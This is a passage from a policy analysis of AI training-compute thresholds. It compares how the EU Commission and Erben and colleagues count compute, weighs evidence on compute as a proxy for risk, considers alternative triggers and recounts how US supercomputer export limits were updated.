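Erben and colleagues' "inclusionary-by-default" approach counts all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. When it is unclear whether a technique counts, they ask whether the computation updates the final model's parameters and whether it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. If either answer is yes, the computation counts.

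Despite its name, this approach excludes more compute than the Commission's does. The Commission's general rule counts the compute used to generate a reusable set of training data, because generating that data improves a model's capabilities, but this compute fails both of the study's tests.

| Case | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Counts generating it, including samples thrown away, unless the data is public | Leave it out if other models could reuse the data |
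| Distillation | Excludes training the parent model | Count running the parent model, but not training it |
| Reinforcement learning | Has no specific rule, but excludes training reward models | Count whatever depends on the model's current state |
| Mixture-of-experts models | Has no specific rule; the general formula counts operations performed | Count only the active parameters |
| Discarded runs | Excludes them if only people learned from them | Leave them out |
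| Merged models | Includes the training of all the combined weights | Count a shared base once, then add the separate training of each model |
| Later fine-tuning | Counts it if the same provider does it | Count it as a direct parameter update |

### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is training data that a model has generated. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the guidelines require it to count the compute used to generate all 100. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. A developer that keeps one sample in ten therefore uses about twenty operations per parameter to generate each token it keeps. If the generating model is the same size as the one in training, generating the data takes more than three times as much compute as training on it.

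Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data, because anyone can reuse the data for another model, much like text written by people. They also doubt that an auditor could tell which parts of a dataset are synthetic, or which model generated them. These objections are reasonable, but they acknowledge that recital 111 explicitly names synthetic data generation, so the Commission could hardly have followed their advice. The Commission does exempt publicly accessible synthetic data, since a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public data.

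Distillation is a bigger gap in the count. The guidelines and the study both exclude the compute used to train the large parent model. Running the parent to produce private training data for the smaller model would probably count under both, but that is usually a small part of the compute involved. The European count therefore has the same gap that New York's clause on distilled models was meant to close.

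### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives scores, and its parameters are then adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The attempts can take far more compute than the adjustments. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations searching for each move and about 10^11 learning from that move, so counting only the parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the compute. They count the search because the positions it produced were mainly useful for training that program at that stage.

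The guidelines' annex on counting doesn't name reinforcement learning, but its general rule seems to include the compute used to generate the model's attempts, since these clearly contribute to the model's capabilities. However, the annex excludes the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores the attempts. Erben and colleagues would count both models if they improve each other during training.

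This gap in the guidelines may become more important. According to the study, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on training after the main run. The researchers say they probably would not have anticipated this a year earlier.

Other late stages of training use almost no compute. The study's example is Tülu 405B, a version of Llama that the research institute AllenAI trained further. One stage, which used pairs of better and worse answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one part in 80,000 of the original model's compute, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of such techniques if together they use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. They also warn that techniques that use little compute can improve the capabilities a regulator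 worries about. Their exemption would also need care near a threshold, because a developer that has tracked 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and left 19% of its total untracked has already passed 10^25.

### Mixture-of-experts and merged models

A mixture-of-experts model consists partly of many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Most of its parameters are not used for any given token, so the N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, uses this method for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The result is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25, about thirty times as much and well above the European threshold.

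The guidelines avoid this mistake, though not very clearly. They define P (their symbol for N) as the total number of parameters, but they offer the formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. For other models, developers can use the more general formula, which multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass.

Developers can also build a mixture-of-experts model by combining existing models. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest, which gives 10^25, because combining existing abilities doesn't necessarily create new ones. They admit that a developer could then hide compute by adding many slightly smaller models to one large one. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train any existing weights that go into a model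 also counts, which gives 10^26. The Commission's rule is much harder to evade, but it may overstate what the combined model can do.

The study and the guidelines differ less on merging, where a developer averages the parameters of several models into one set. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, makes three specialised versions with a further 5 × 10^23 each, and merges them. The study's rule counts the base once, for a total of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, whereas counting it three times would give about 2.6 × 10^25. The guidelines don't explicitly address a shared base, but counting the same training run three times would be hard to justify.

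### Discarded runs

Meta trained a series of small models, with compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, to work out how large its flagship model should be. Neither the Commission nor Erben and colleagues would count such experiments, because the experiments improved the flagship only through what Meta's engineers learned. Both would also exclude failed attempts to generate synthetic data if the developer discards the results. Counting research compute would also be awkward in practice, because one experiment may inform a dozen later models.

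### Fine-tuning and the one-third rule

When a provider fine-tunes its own model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the compute to its total, even if the fine-tuning happens after release. Erben and colleagues point out that developers sometimes freeze part of a model while they train the rest. A frozen parameter takes four operations per token instead of six, because the computer doesn't have to calculate an update for it.

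Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. Its documentation and copyright duties then cover only the modification. But if the original posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties.

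A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the one-third criterion and describes it as primarily forward-looking. It chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute.

If a company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk this is about 3.3 × 10^24. If Meta had not published its figures, a company modifying Llama would become a provider at roughly a quarter of the compute it takes now. The one-third rule is simple to apply, but it doesn't measure how much a model's behaviour changes, and a modest amount of fine-tuning can change it considerably. Another study in the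 JRC collection proposes classifying modified models by changes in their behaviour.

### No standard method for all architectures

Erben and colleagues admit that there is still no standard way to measure training compute across different architectures and training methods. The parameter-based formula needs adjusting whenever a design departs from the standard one. The hardware-based method works better for unusual designs, but it can't separate computing that counts from computing that doesn't if both run on the same chips. It also fails when part of the work happens on someone else's hardware, for example when a developer pays to generate data with a closed model.

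The study's treatment of BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with additions, shows how uncertain the adjustments can be. Erben and colleagues suggest that the six in the formula could fall to 0.16 for a large model of this kind. They get this number by dividing six by the amount of energy saved, but using less energy per operation does not reduce the number of operations. The guidelines count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, which seems to rule out such a reduction.

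The researchers also warn that any definition gives developers a reason to design models that technically comply but evade the purpose of the count. The Commission keeps its list of exclusions open to change because technology evolves. A changeable list makes evasion harder, but a developer planning a model two years ahead can't be sure which rules will apply when the model is finished.

### When a developer has to notify

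Article 52 of the AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold of 10^25 FLOP or after they know that it will. For a large run, the developer knows before training begins. Meta chose the size of Llama 3.1 405B to suit a planned budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so it could have notified a regulator at that point. At the speed Meta reports for 16,384 chips, the run would have crossed the threshold after about 18 days. If the two weeks started only then, the Commission might not learn about such a model until a month into its training.

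The guidelines therefore tell developers to estimate the cumulative total before the main run starts, including any later stages they plan, and to notify the Commission if the estimate exceeds the threshold. A developer whose estimate is lower must keep monitoring its compute use throughout the model's life. If a developer fails to give a required notification, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the company.

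Erben and colleagues propose that a developer send a short notice once it has decided how much compute to allocate, a more detailed one when training is complete, and a last one when the model is final. They are inconsistent about how early the first notice could come, suggesting in one place that developers know one to three weeks before the main run and in another that allocation decisions are typically final three to four weeks before it. Both figures are educated guesses, since companies publish little about their planning.

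The first notice would mainly give the regulator time to prepare. It would contain little information about risk, because nobody can test a model before it exists. If arranging an evaluation takes four weeks, the notice has to arrive at least four weeks before the model is finished. The study recommends that the notice include the type and number of chips, their expected utilisation, the length of the run and the basic design of the model. The guidelines call for the estimate and an explanation of how the developer reached it.

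Staged notices suit a model with one long main run and a short period of refinement. They work less well if a developer trains a model continuously, or stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and decides months later to add a large round of reinforcement learning. In the second case, the developer can't know at the outset that the model will exceed the threshold, and the two weeks begin only when the new plan makes clear that it will.

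## How well does training compute identify the models that matter?

Training compute is a good guide to which models are the most capable of their time, but a poor guide to whether a model has reached a particular capability level. Developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability, and since late 2024 they have also made large gains from compute used after the main training run. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore misses a growing number of capable models. It also covers a growing number of unremarkable ones, because training budgets keep rising and chips keep getting cheaper.

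### The case for a first filter

Researchers have repeatedly found that a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls predictably as training compute increases. They call these patterns scaling laws. A model with a lower loss tends to do better at useful tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm because people can misuse it for more dangerous purposes and more people come to rely on it.

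Heim and Koessler base their case on three correlations, which they acknowledge are imperfect. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones. The harm a model causes also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions can respond. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

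They defend it anyway, mainly because a regulator can get the number early and with little effort. The law can therefore require a developer to put protections against theft in place before the model exists, and cloud companies can check the figure. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares universities and start-ups. And it is fairly hard to manipulate, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a worse model, whereas it can lower a benchmark score without making the model worse.

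A regulator can learn more about a model's risk by testing what it can do than by measuring its training compute, but testing takes a lot of work and can't start until the model exists. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute only to choose which models to test.

### Hooker's objection

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker disputes the first step in the argument. She writes, in a passage that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes, that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concludes that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

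Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a summary of the evidence for policymakers that draws on Hooker's essay, compares compute thresholds with thresholds in medicine and aviation. Doctors use low birth weight to identify babies at risk because the relationship between weight and harm is direct and well documented. AI methods change too quickly for compute to have such a relationship with harm. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a system that recognised cats in images, and a year later other researchers did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

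Cohere also lists small models that outperform larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, beats Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. These comparisons exaggerate how often a model trained with less compute is more capable, because they are based on parameter counts rather than compute. A developer can train a small model on so much text that it takes more compute than a larger one, as the Commission's own examples show.

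The summary also claims that existing models were unlikely to meet the current thresholds. That was true of the American threshold in July 2024, but GPT-4 and a few other models had probably already passed the European one.

Hooker, like Heim and Koessler, thinks compute is a crude measure of risk, but they disagree about how quickly it is getting worse. Heim and Koessler expected any change in the relationship between compute and risk to be gradual, which would give regulators time to adjust. Hooker thought the relationship was already changing rapidly.

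### How the claims have held up

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the best test of the link between training compute and capability. The researchers collected training figures for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They used a regression to separate the effect of compute from progress shared by the whole field, each company's own methods, and factors particular to each model.

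A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which would take a model from answering 50% of the questions correctly to about 69%. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. This supports Heim and Koessler's view that a regulator looking for the most capable models should look at the largest training runs.

Across all 809 models, though, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores, and 45% among the major developers. Even among models from the same company and period, the most efficient tenth got at least 41 times as much out of their compute as the least efficient tenth. At that ratio, an efficient model trained with 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP could match an inefficient one trained with 10^25. The American and European thresholds differ by only a factor of ten, so the choice between them matters less than this difference in training efficiency.

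Mertens and colleagues report that training compute rose almost 5,000-fold between the best early frontier model, Llama 2 70B, and the best late one, GPT-4.5, but this figure may be too high. OpenAI has not published the compute for GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI estimates it at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A five-thousandth of that is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to train a model of Llama's size on only about 30 billion tokens, whereas Meta used about 2 trillion. Mertens and colleagues must have assumed a much larger figure for GPT-4.5. If Epoch's estimate is closer, scale explains less of the progress at the frontier than they report, though probably still a large share.

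The evidence is weaker for the claim that outsiders can check a model's training compute. Epoch tried to list every publicly disclosed model above 10^25 FLOP and found 33, but it rates its estimate as high-precision for only nine of them. For many of the others, it had to work backwards from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the European threshold, but the true figure is 7.9 × 10^24. Cloud companies could check compute much more accurately, but the public will mostly have to guess until a law makes use of them.

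Developers can know a model's training compute early. Epoch could list Llama 4 Behemoth at a preliminary 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP while Meta was still training it, because Meta had announced the size of the model and its dataset.

The link between training compute and cost is weakening, as Heim and Koessler predicted. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices fall accordingly, a training run of 10^25 FLOP that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about $3.2 million in 2026 and $1.4 million in 2028. Many start-ups that the threshold was supposed to spare could afford that.

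### Algorithmic efficiency

Researchers keep finding better designs, cleaner data and better training methods, so the compute needed for a given ability falls. If a capability takes C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, then after t years it takes:

C / r^t

If training efficiency improves threefold each year, a capability that requires 10^25 FLOP today would require about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in two years. If it improves sixfold each year, the requirement would fall to about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

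| Years later | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

The European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose at 10^23 FLOP. In the last row, the model stays well above that level at the slower rate but falls below it at the faster rate.

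The evidence does not show which column is right. Mertens and colleagues find that shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given MMLU-Pro score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. That is roughly 3.4-fold a year, because the midpoints of their first and last periods are about 20 months apart. On a mathematics benchmark the factor was 11, or about 4.4-fold a year.

But these figures leave out what individual companies learned and kept secret. Mertens and colleagues also looked for the smallest model from any major developer that could reach a fixed, rather low score. The compute it needed fell 50-fold in a little over two years, or at least sixfold a year. When they included small developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

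Those last two figures come from the best models of their kind, which may be unusually good at the test rather than unusually able in general. The best case may still be the relevant one for a regulator, because a threshold meant to catch every model with a dangerous ability has to be low enough to catch the one trained with the least compute, and that level is hard to estimate from the average model.

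The starting point is as uncertain as the rate. Nobody has shown that any particular dangerous ability first appeared at 10^25, so the table shows how quickly a threshold loses its original meaning, not when it becomes unsafe.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because that is what the scaling laws describe and because later stages usually added only about 1% to it (14% in the largest typical case they knew of). They also argued that developers fine-tune the same model so often that recounting each time would be impractical.

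They cited estimates that improvements from the later stages can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, and suggested setting thresholds low enough to allow for this. But they did not expect these improvements to let a small model overtake one pre-trained with several orders of magnitude more compute.

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, that September. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since that release, but by only 6 points a year among models that do not reason this way.

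This suggests that more than half of the recent pace depends on techniques that a count of pre-training compute leaves out. The two groups may also differ in other ways, since developers now put their best work into reasoning models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use pre-training compute as their example of a regulatory proxy that went wrong. They argue that pre-training compute still matters, but that reinforcement learning and inference compute have become relatively more important.

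Hooker was therefore more accurate about the speed of the change. Heim and Koessler were right that pre-training would continue to matter, since the strongest reasoning models seem to be built on large pre-trained ones. For this reason, Epoch AI includes o1 and o3 among its models above 10^25, but it thinks the smaller versions, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, are probably below the threshold.

The European count partly solves this problem by including later training that improves a model. That rule looks better than it did in 2024 because reinforcement learning can now take a substantial share of the total compute. But adding operations together assumes that each one contributes equally at every stage of training. Heim and Koessler's first objection still applies, because the scaling laws give no basis for that assumption.

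### Extra compute at inference

A developer can also get better answers from a finished model, without any more training compute, by letting it use more compute on each question. The model can reason at greater length, or produce several answers from which the system selects the best. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 10^14 operations. If the model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning first, it uses about a hundred times as many.

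Training compute thresholds were designed for models whose abilities are largely fixed when training ends. When a model can use extra compute to answer a question, its abilities also depend partly on how much the user spends. An attacker who needs a single answer can spend thousands of times more on it than a company serving millions of customers can spend on each of theirs. Epoch AI reports that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the level.

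Training compute thresholds are hard to fix by also counting inference compute. A popular, harmless chatbot uses an enormous amount of compute in total, while a dangerous use might need very little, so a regulator would have to look at compute per task. The developer of a downloadable model never sees that figure.

Developers can also deliberately stay below a threshold by changing where they use their compute. Cohere warned in 2024 that thresholds would give developers a reason to do this instead of reducing risk. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because developers also have good commercial reasons to make the same choices.

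### Dangerous models missed, harmless models caught

As efficiency improves, and as later training and inference add more to a model's abilities, dangerous models can appear below a threshold that would once have caught them. Thresholds can also miss specialised models. According to Heim and Koessler, AI tools for biology generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and researchers know much less about how these tools' abilities grow with scale.

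Compute thresholds catch harmless models mainly because companies spend more and chips get cheaper. Epoch finds that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Its research summary lists Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known, which is fifty times the European threshold of 10^25. In 2024 Heim and Koessler treated models between 10^25 and 10^26 as the frontier, and warned that a threshold below the frontier was the most likely to burden developers of harmless models. The European threshold is now below the frontier because training compute has grown while the threshold has stayed the same.

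A fixed threshold can become both too high and too low. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP using ordinary methods may be harmless and still face every duty, while a better-made model with a tenth of the compute faces none. Raising the threshold would exempt more models of both kinds and lowering it would cover more of both, so the right direction depends on which mistake is worse. A needless evaluation costs a company some money, while a missed model could contribute to a catastrophe. This is an argument for accepting that the threshold will cover many harmless models, provided that regulators can cope with them.

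### How many models will the thresholds catch?

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. The median for models above 10^26 FLOP is 81. The number of models added is forecast to rise each year. Kumar and Manning project total training compute and divide it among models of different sizes, following past patterns. They therefore assume that compute will keep growing and that developers will distribute it in roughly the same way.

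Epoch AI's list of 33 models, which runs to the middle of 2025, gives a rough check on the forecast. Epoch could not rule out another 22, so the true figure was between 33 and 55, excluding undisclosed models. On the lower count, developers had added about 14 models a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. To reach 165 by the end of 2028, they would need to add nearly 40 a year. Reaching even the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range would take 20 a year. The forecast therefore depends on an acceleration that is plausible if training keeps getting cheaper, but that had not happened when Epoch's list ended.

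Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of models above the American threshold. It first projects the size of each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models fall below the largest in roughly the pattern seen since 2010, adjusted for how many companies compete near the top. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, with a computing cluster that costs $200 billion by 2030, and the number of notable new models grows by 18% a year.

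On these assumptions, about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. If the number grows steadily in between, it will be about 120 at the end of 2028, about 50% more than Kumar and Manning's median. Epoch's range for 2030 is wide, from 61 models if investment stalls to 528 in a boom.

Both forecasts may understate how many models a regulator would have to oversee. Epoch counts only models that are notable for their performance, cost, use or influence, and it counts a model and its fine-tuned versions as one model. A law that treated each substantially modified version as a new model would cover more models.

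Few of these models will be near the frontier. In Epoch's median scenario, only 11 of the notable models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest. Regulators would have to find those 11 among all the models above the threshold, with little outside help. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes probably employ only a few hundred people full time to evaluate the safety of frontier models.

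### Adjusting compute for efficiency

One alternative is to adjust the compute count for better methods. A model's effective compute is the amount it would have needed to perform as well with older methods. If methods are nine times as efficient as they were two years ago, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP today has an effective compute of 9 × 10^24 FLOP relative to those older methods.

This would address the first of the three changes, but Heim and Koessler advised regulators against it in 2024. The result depends on the test used to compare performance, and researchers disagree about which test to use and whether to apply it before or after fine-tuning. A company can calculate effective compute for its own models, but an outsider would need commercial secrets to do the same. The estimates by Mertens and colleagues support this advice. They put the improvement over about two years at 7.5-fold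 or 50-fold, depending on the measure, so a company could dispute any correction the regulator chose.

### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for triggers based on the company instead of the model. Both also contributed to the paper by Brundage and colleagues, which makes a related argument about audits. It argues that risk comes from the interaction of a company's AI systems, its hardware and how the company is run. An inspector who examines one product at a time may miss weak security across the company, or a dangerous model that it uses internally but never releases.

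A company-based trigger also avoids much of the difficulty of counting compute. If the law applies to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI development, it doesn't matter whether the money goes to pre-training, reinforcement learning or experiments. The regulator would also deal with perhaps a dozen companies instead of 165 models.

Company-based triggers can miss a small firm that builds on someone else's published model. Such a firm might produce something dangerous for a few million dollars, and a trigger set high enough to exempt start-ups would exempt it too. The California working group was sceptical of triggers based on a developer's size, and was probably right in this kind of case. These triggers are better suited to duties that concern the whole organisation, such as security and whistleblower protection, than to finding every dangerous model.

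California, New York and Illinois use revenue to decide which companies face their heaviest duties, but it is a worse measure of a company than spending on development. Accountants already audit revenue, which is an advantage. However, a well-funded laboratory can train an extremely capable model before it has sold anything, and a large software company may earn billions from products that have nothing to do with AI.

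### Counting users

Training compute does not measure how many people use a model. Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, propose a trigger based on reach, which they define as the number of people who interact directly with a model. A biased model trained with little compute can still do widespread damage if a hundred million people use it. Once providers passed a reporting threshold, they would report how many users they have, including those who reach the model through other companies' software.

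Under the EU AI Act, the Commission's criteria for designating a model already include its number of registered users. The act also presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the Union use it.

Reach does not help identify a model that one person could use to design a weapon. No one can measure it before release, so it cannot trigger precautions during training. It is also difficult to measure for models that people download and run on their own machines. Reach is best seen as a trigger for a different set of risks, and Fernandez Llorca and colleagues present it as a complement to compute and capability.

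### Combining the criteria

A legislator who combines criteria has to decide whether a model must meet all of them or just one, and this choice probably matters more than the exact numbers. California's heaviest duties apply only if a model exceeds 10^26 FLOP and its developer earns more than $500 million. Requiring both covers fewer harmless models than either test would alone, but it misses every dangerous model that fails one of them. If either test is enough, the law misses fewer dangerous models but covers more harmless ones.

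All three changes that weaken compute thresholds cause the thresholds to miss models that matter, so they are not a reason to add a second condition with "and". Adding a revenue condition may be worthwhile because it lowers compliance costs, but it still leaves efficient small models outside the law. The European approach suits the problem better because the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. However, a reasoning model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP does not trigger a notice, so the Commission has to learn about it from the scientific panel, published test results or the harm it has done.

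Brundage and colleagues instead define the frontier by performance, as any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition keeps up with the technology automatically, whatever mixture of training and inference produced the result. They acknowledge that if progress slowed, very few systems would be in scope, because a system would have to be almost as good as the best to qualify. The definition would also miss a specialised model with one dangerous ability and poor general scores, so they suggest separate thresholds for particular risks. A developer also cannot know whether its model qualifies until it has built it. Of these measures, only compute both describes the model itself and is available in time for duties that begin before training.

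## How can a numerical threshold be kept up to date?

A law with a compute threshold needs a way to update that threshold, because the largest training runs keep growing while the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling. The United States had a similar problem with its export limits on fast computers, and raised them from 195 to 190,000 million operations per second between 1992 and 2002. Officials kept the limits above the speed of ordinary machines, but congressional auditors repeatedly found that officials had not properly assessed what foreign militaries could do with the newly exportable computers. The European Commission is legally required to keep the AI Act's threshold current, and by late 2026 it had apparently not changed the number.

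### The limits on exporting fast computers

A fast computer can help a government forecast the weather or simulate a nuclear explosion, so the United States requires a licence to export one to certain countries. Until 2006 it rated computers by their composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). CTP measures speed, as FLOP/s does, so it describes a machine rather than a training run.

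McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress, describe how the limits rose.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Exports it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | High-performance computers in general |
| 1994 | 1,500 | High-performance computers in general |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China |
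| July 1999 | 12,300 | The same |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | The same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Sales to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while sales to states such as Iran and North Korea were practically banned. The limits for Russia and China, which caused most of the argument, rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months.

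The government had little choice but to raise its export-control thresholds for computers somewhat. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the speed that had defined a high-performance computer in 1992. Without the increases, the Commerce Department would have had to license exports of ordinary office computers. AI thresholds become outdated even faster. Epoch AI reports that the compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold each year, a rate at which a 27-fold increase takes about two years.

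CTP also overstated the scientific ability of ordinary machines, by as much as a factor of two according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). Manufacturers had added instructions for sound and video to cheap processors, and CTP counted these instructions even though they work on short numbers that are of little use in scientific calculation. CTP arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, which apply a single instruction to a whole list of numbers and matter more for weapons research.

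A bigger problem was that anyone could link computers that weren't subject to export controls into a cluster. Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), reported in *Export Controls* (2000) that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. That was two and a half times the limit for Russia and China. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective.

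Clusters were an imperfect substitute for a supercomputer, though. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to operate, because staff without a vendor's software had to do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand. When the limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) objected that countries of concern could now buy computers they had struggled to build themselves. The controls were therefore probably still slowing some buyers, even if they could not stop a determined one.

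### Which computers could the government still control?

The 1996 limits came largely from a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, tried to establish which computers the government could still control. They considered a machine's power, size and price, how easily its owner could upgrade it, how many units the manufacturer sold, and whether it sold them directly or through dealers. A room-sized machine that the manufacturer installs is easier to track than a small one that dealers sell by the thousand. The researchers argued that even a tracked model becomes uncontrollable after about two years on open sale, as owners replace their machines and the manufacturer loses track of the old ones.

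In a 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman and two colleagues set out the premises needed to justify any limit: some important military problems require fast computers, hostile countries have the skill to work on those problems, and the computers have features that make control possible. Together, these premises mean that the limit has to be above the speed of machines that nobody can control and below the speed that the important military work requires. If uncontrollable machines become fast enough for that work, no limit makes sense.

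In 1995 the range for a workable threshold was already narrow. According to the study's estimates, summarised in GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable, those of up to 7,000 would be by 1997, and many American national security programs used computers of about 7,000 or of 10,000 and above. The government set its limit for Russia and China at 7,000 for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers. The study had put 2,000 well inside the uncontrollable range, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had arrived at that limit.

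GAO had two main criticisms of the study. The first was that the researchers had relied on information from computer companies and offered no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. For example, they wrote that the cost of control had become intolerable but did not estimate it. The second was that they had not assessed what other countries could do with fast computers, although this was part of their assignment. The lead author replied that the government did not collect the necessary data.

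GAO's enquiries suggested that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to Russia or China from foreign suppliers, at least without restrictions. American companies dominated the market, and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar export controls. This weakens the argument that foreign competitors would have made the sales instead, but it doesn't refute the researchers' main point that American machines would leak out through resale whatever other countries did.

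The new limits greatly reduced the work of licensing. The government issued 395 computer export licences in the 1995 fiscal year and 42 in 1997. But exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military, and some misjudged buyers or broke the law. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid $8.5 million after 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

### Setting limits by forecast

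Officials later set the limits mainly by asking what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 the industry expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so the government set the limit at 28,000. In 2002 it raised the limit to 190,000 because that was the rating of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. According to IT World Canada, GAO thought the 2002 increase relied too heavily on evidence from computer industry associations.

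The forecasts were a sensible way to avoid setting limits that would be obsolete when they took effect, but they addressed only availability. A 1997 law also required the president to tell Congress about every significant military use of computers up to a proposed new limit, and how those uses would affect national security. The president's August 2000 report covered 22 of the 172 military applications that researchers had already identified as running on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS.

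The law required officials to justify a new limit in a report, but a poor report had no consequences. GAO found the justifications inadequate in 2000 and again in 2002, and each time the new limit took effect anyway. In 2002, GAO suggested that Congress insist on a full assessment before any further increase, but it eventually closed that suggestion as not implemented. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reached a similar conclusion about the justification for the next change.

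As a result, the limit gradually changed from an estimate of which computers were dangerous to an estimate of which were uncommon. This can be a reasonable policy, since there is little point in licensing something that anyone can buy in a shop. But a weapons calculation that needed 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 still needed no more than that in 2002, when a Russian or Chinese buyer could get 27 times that speed without a licence.

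### Replacing the measure

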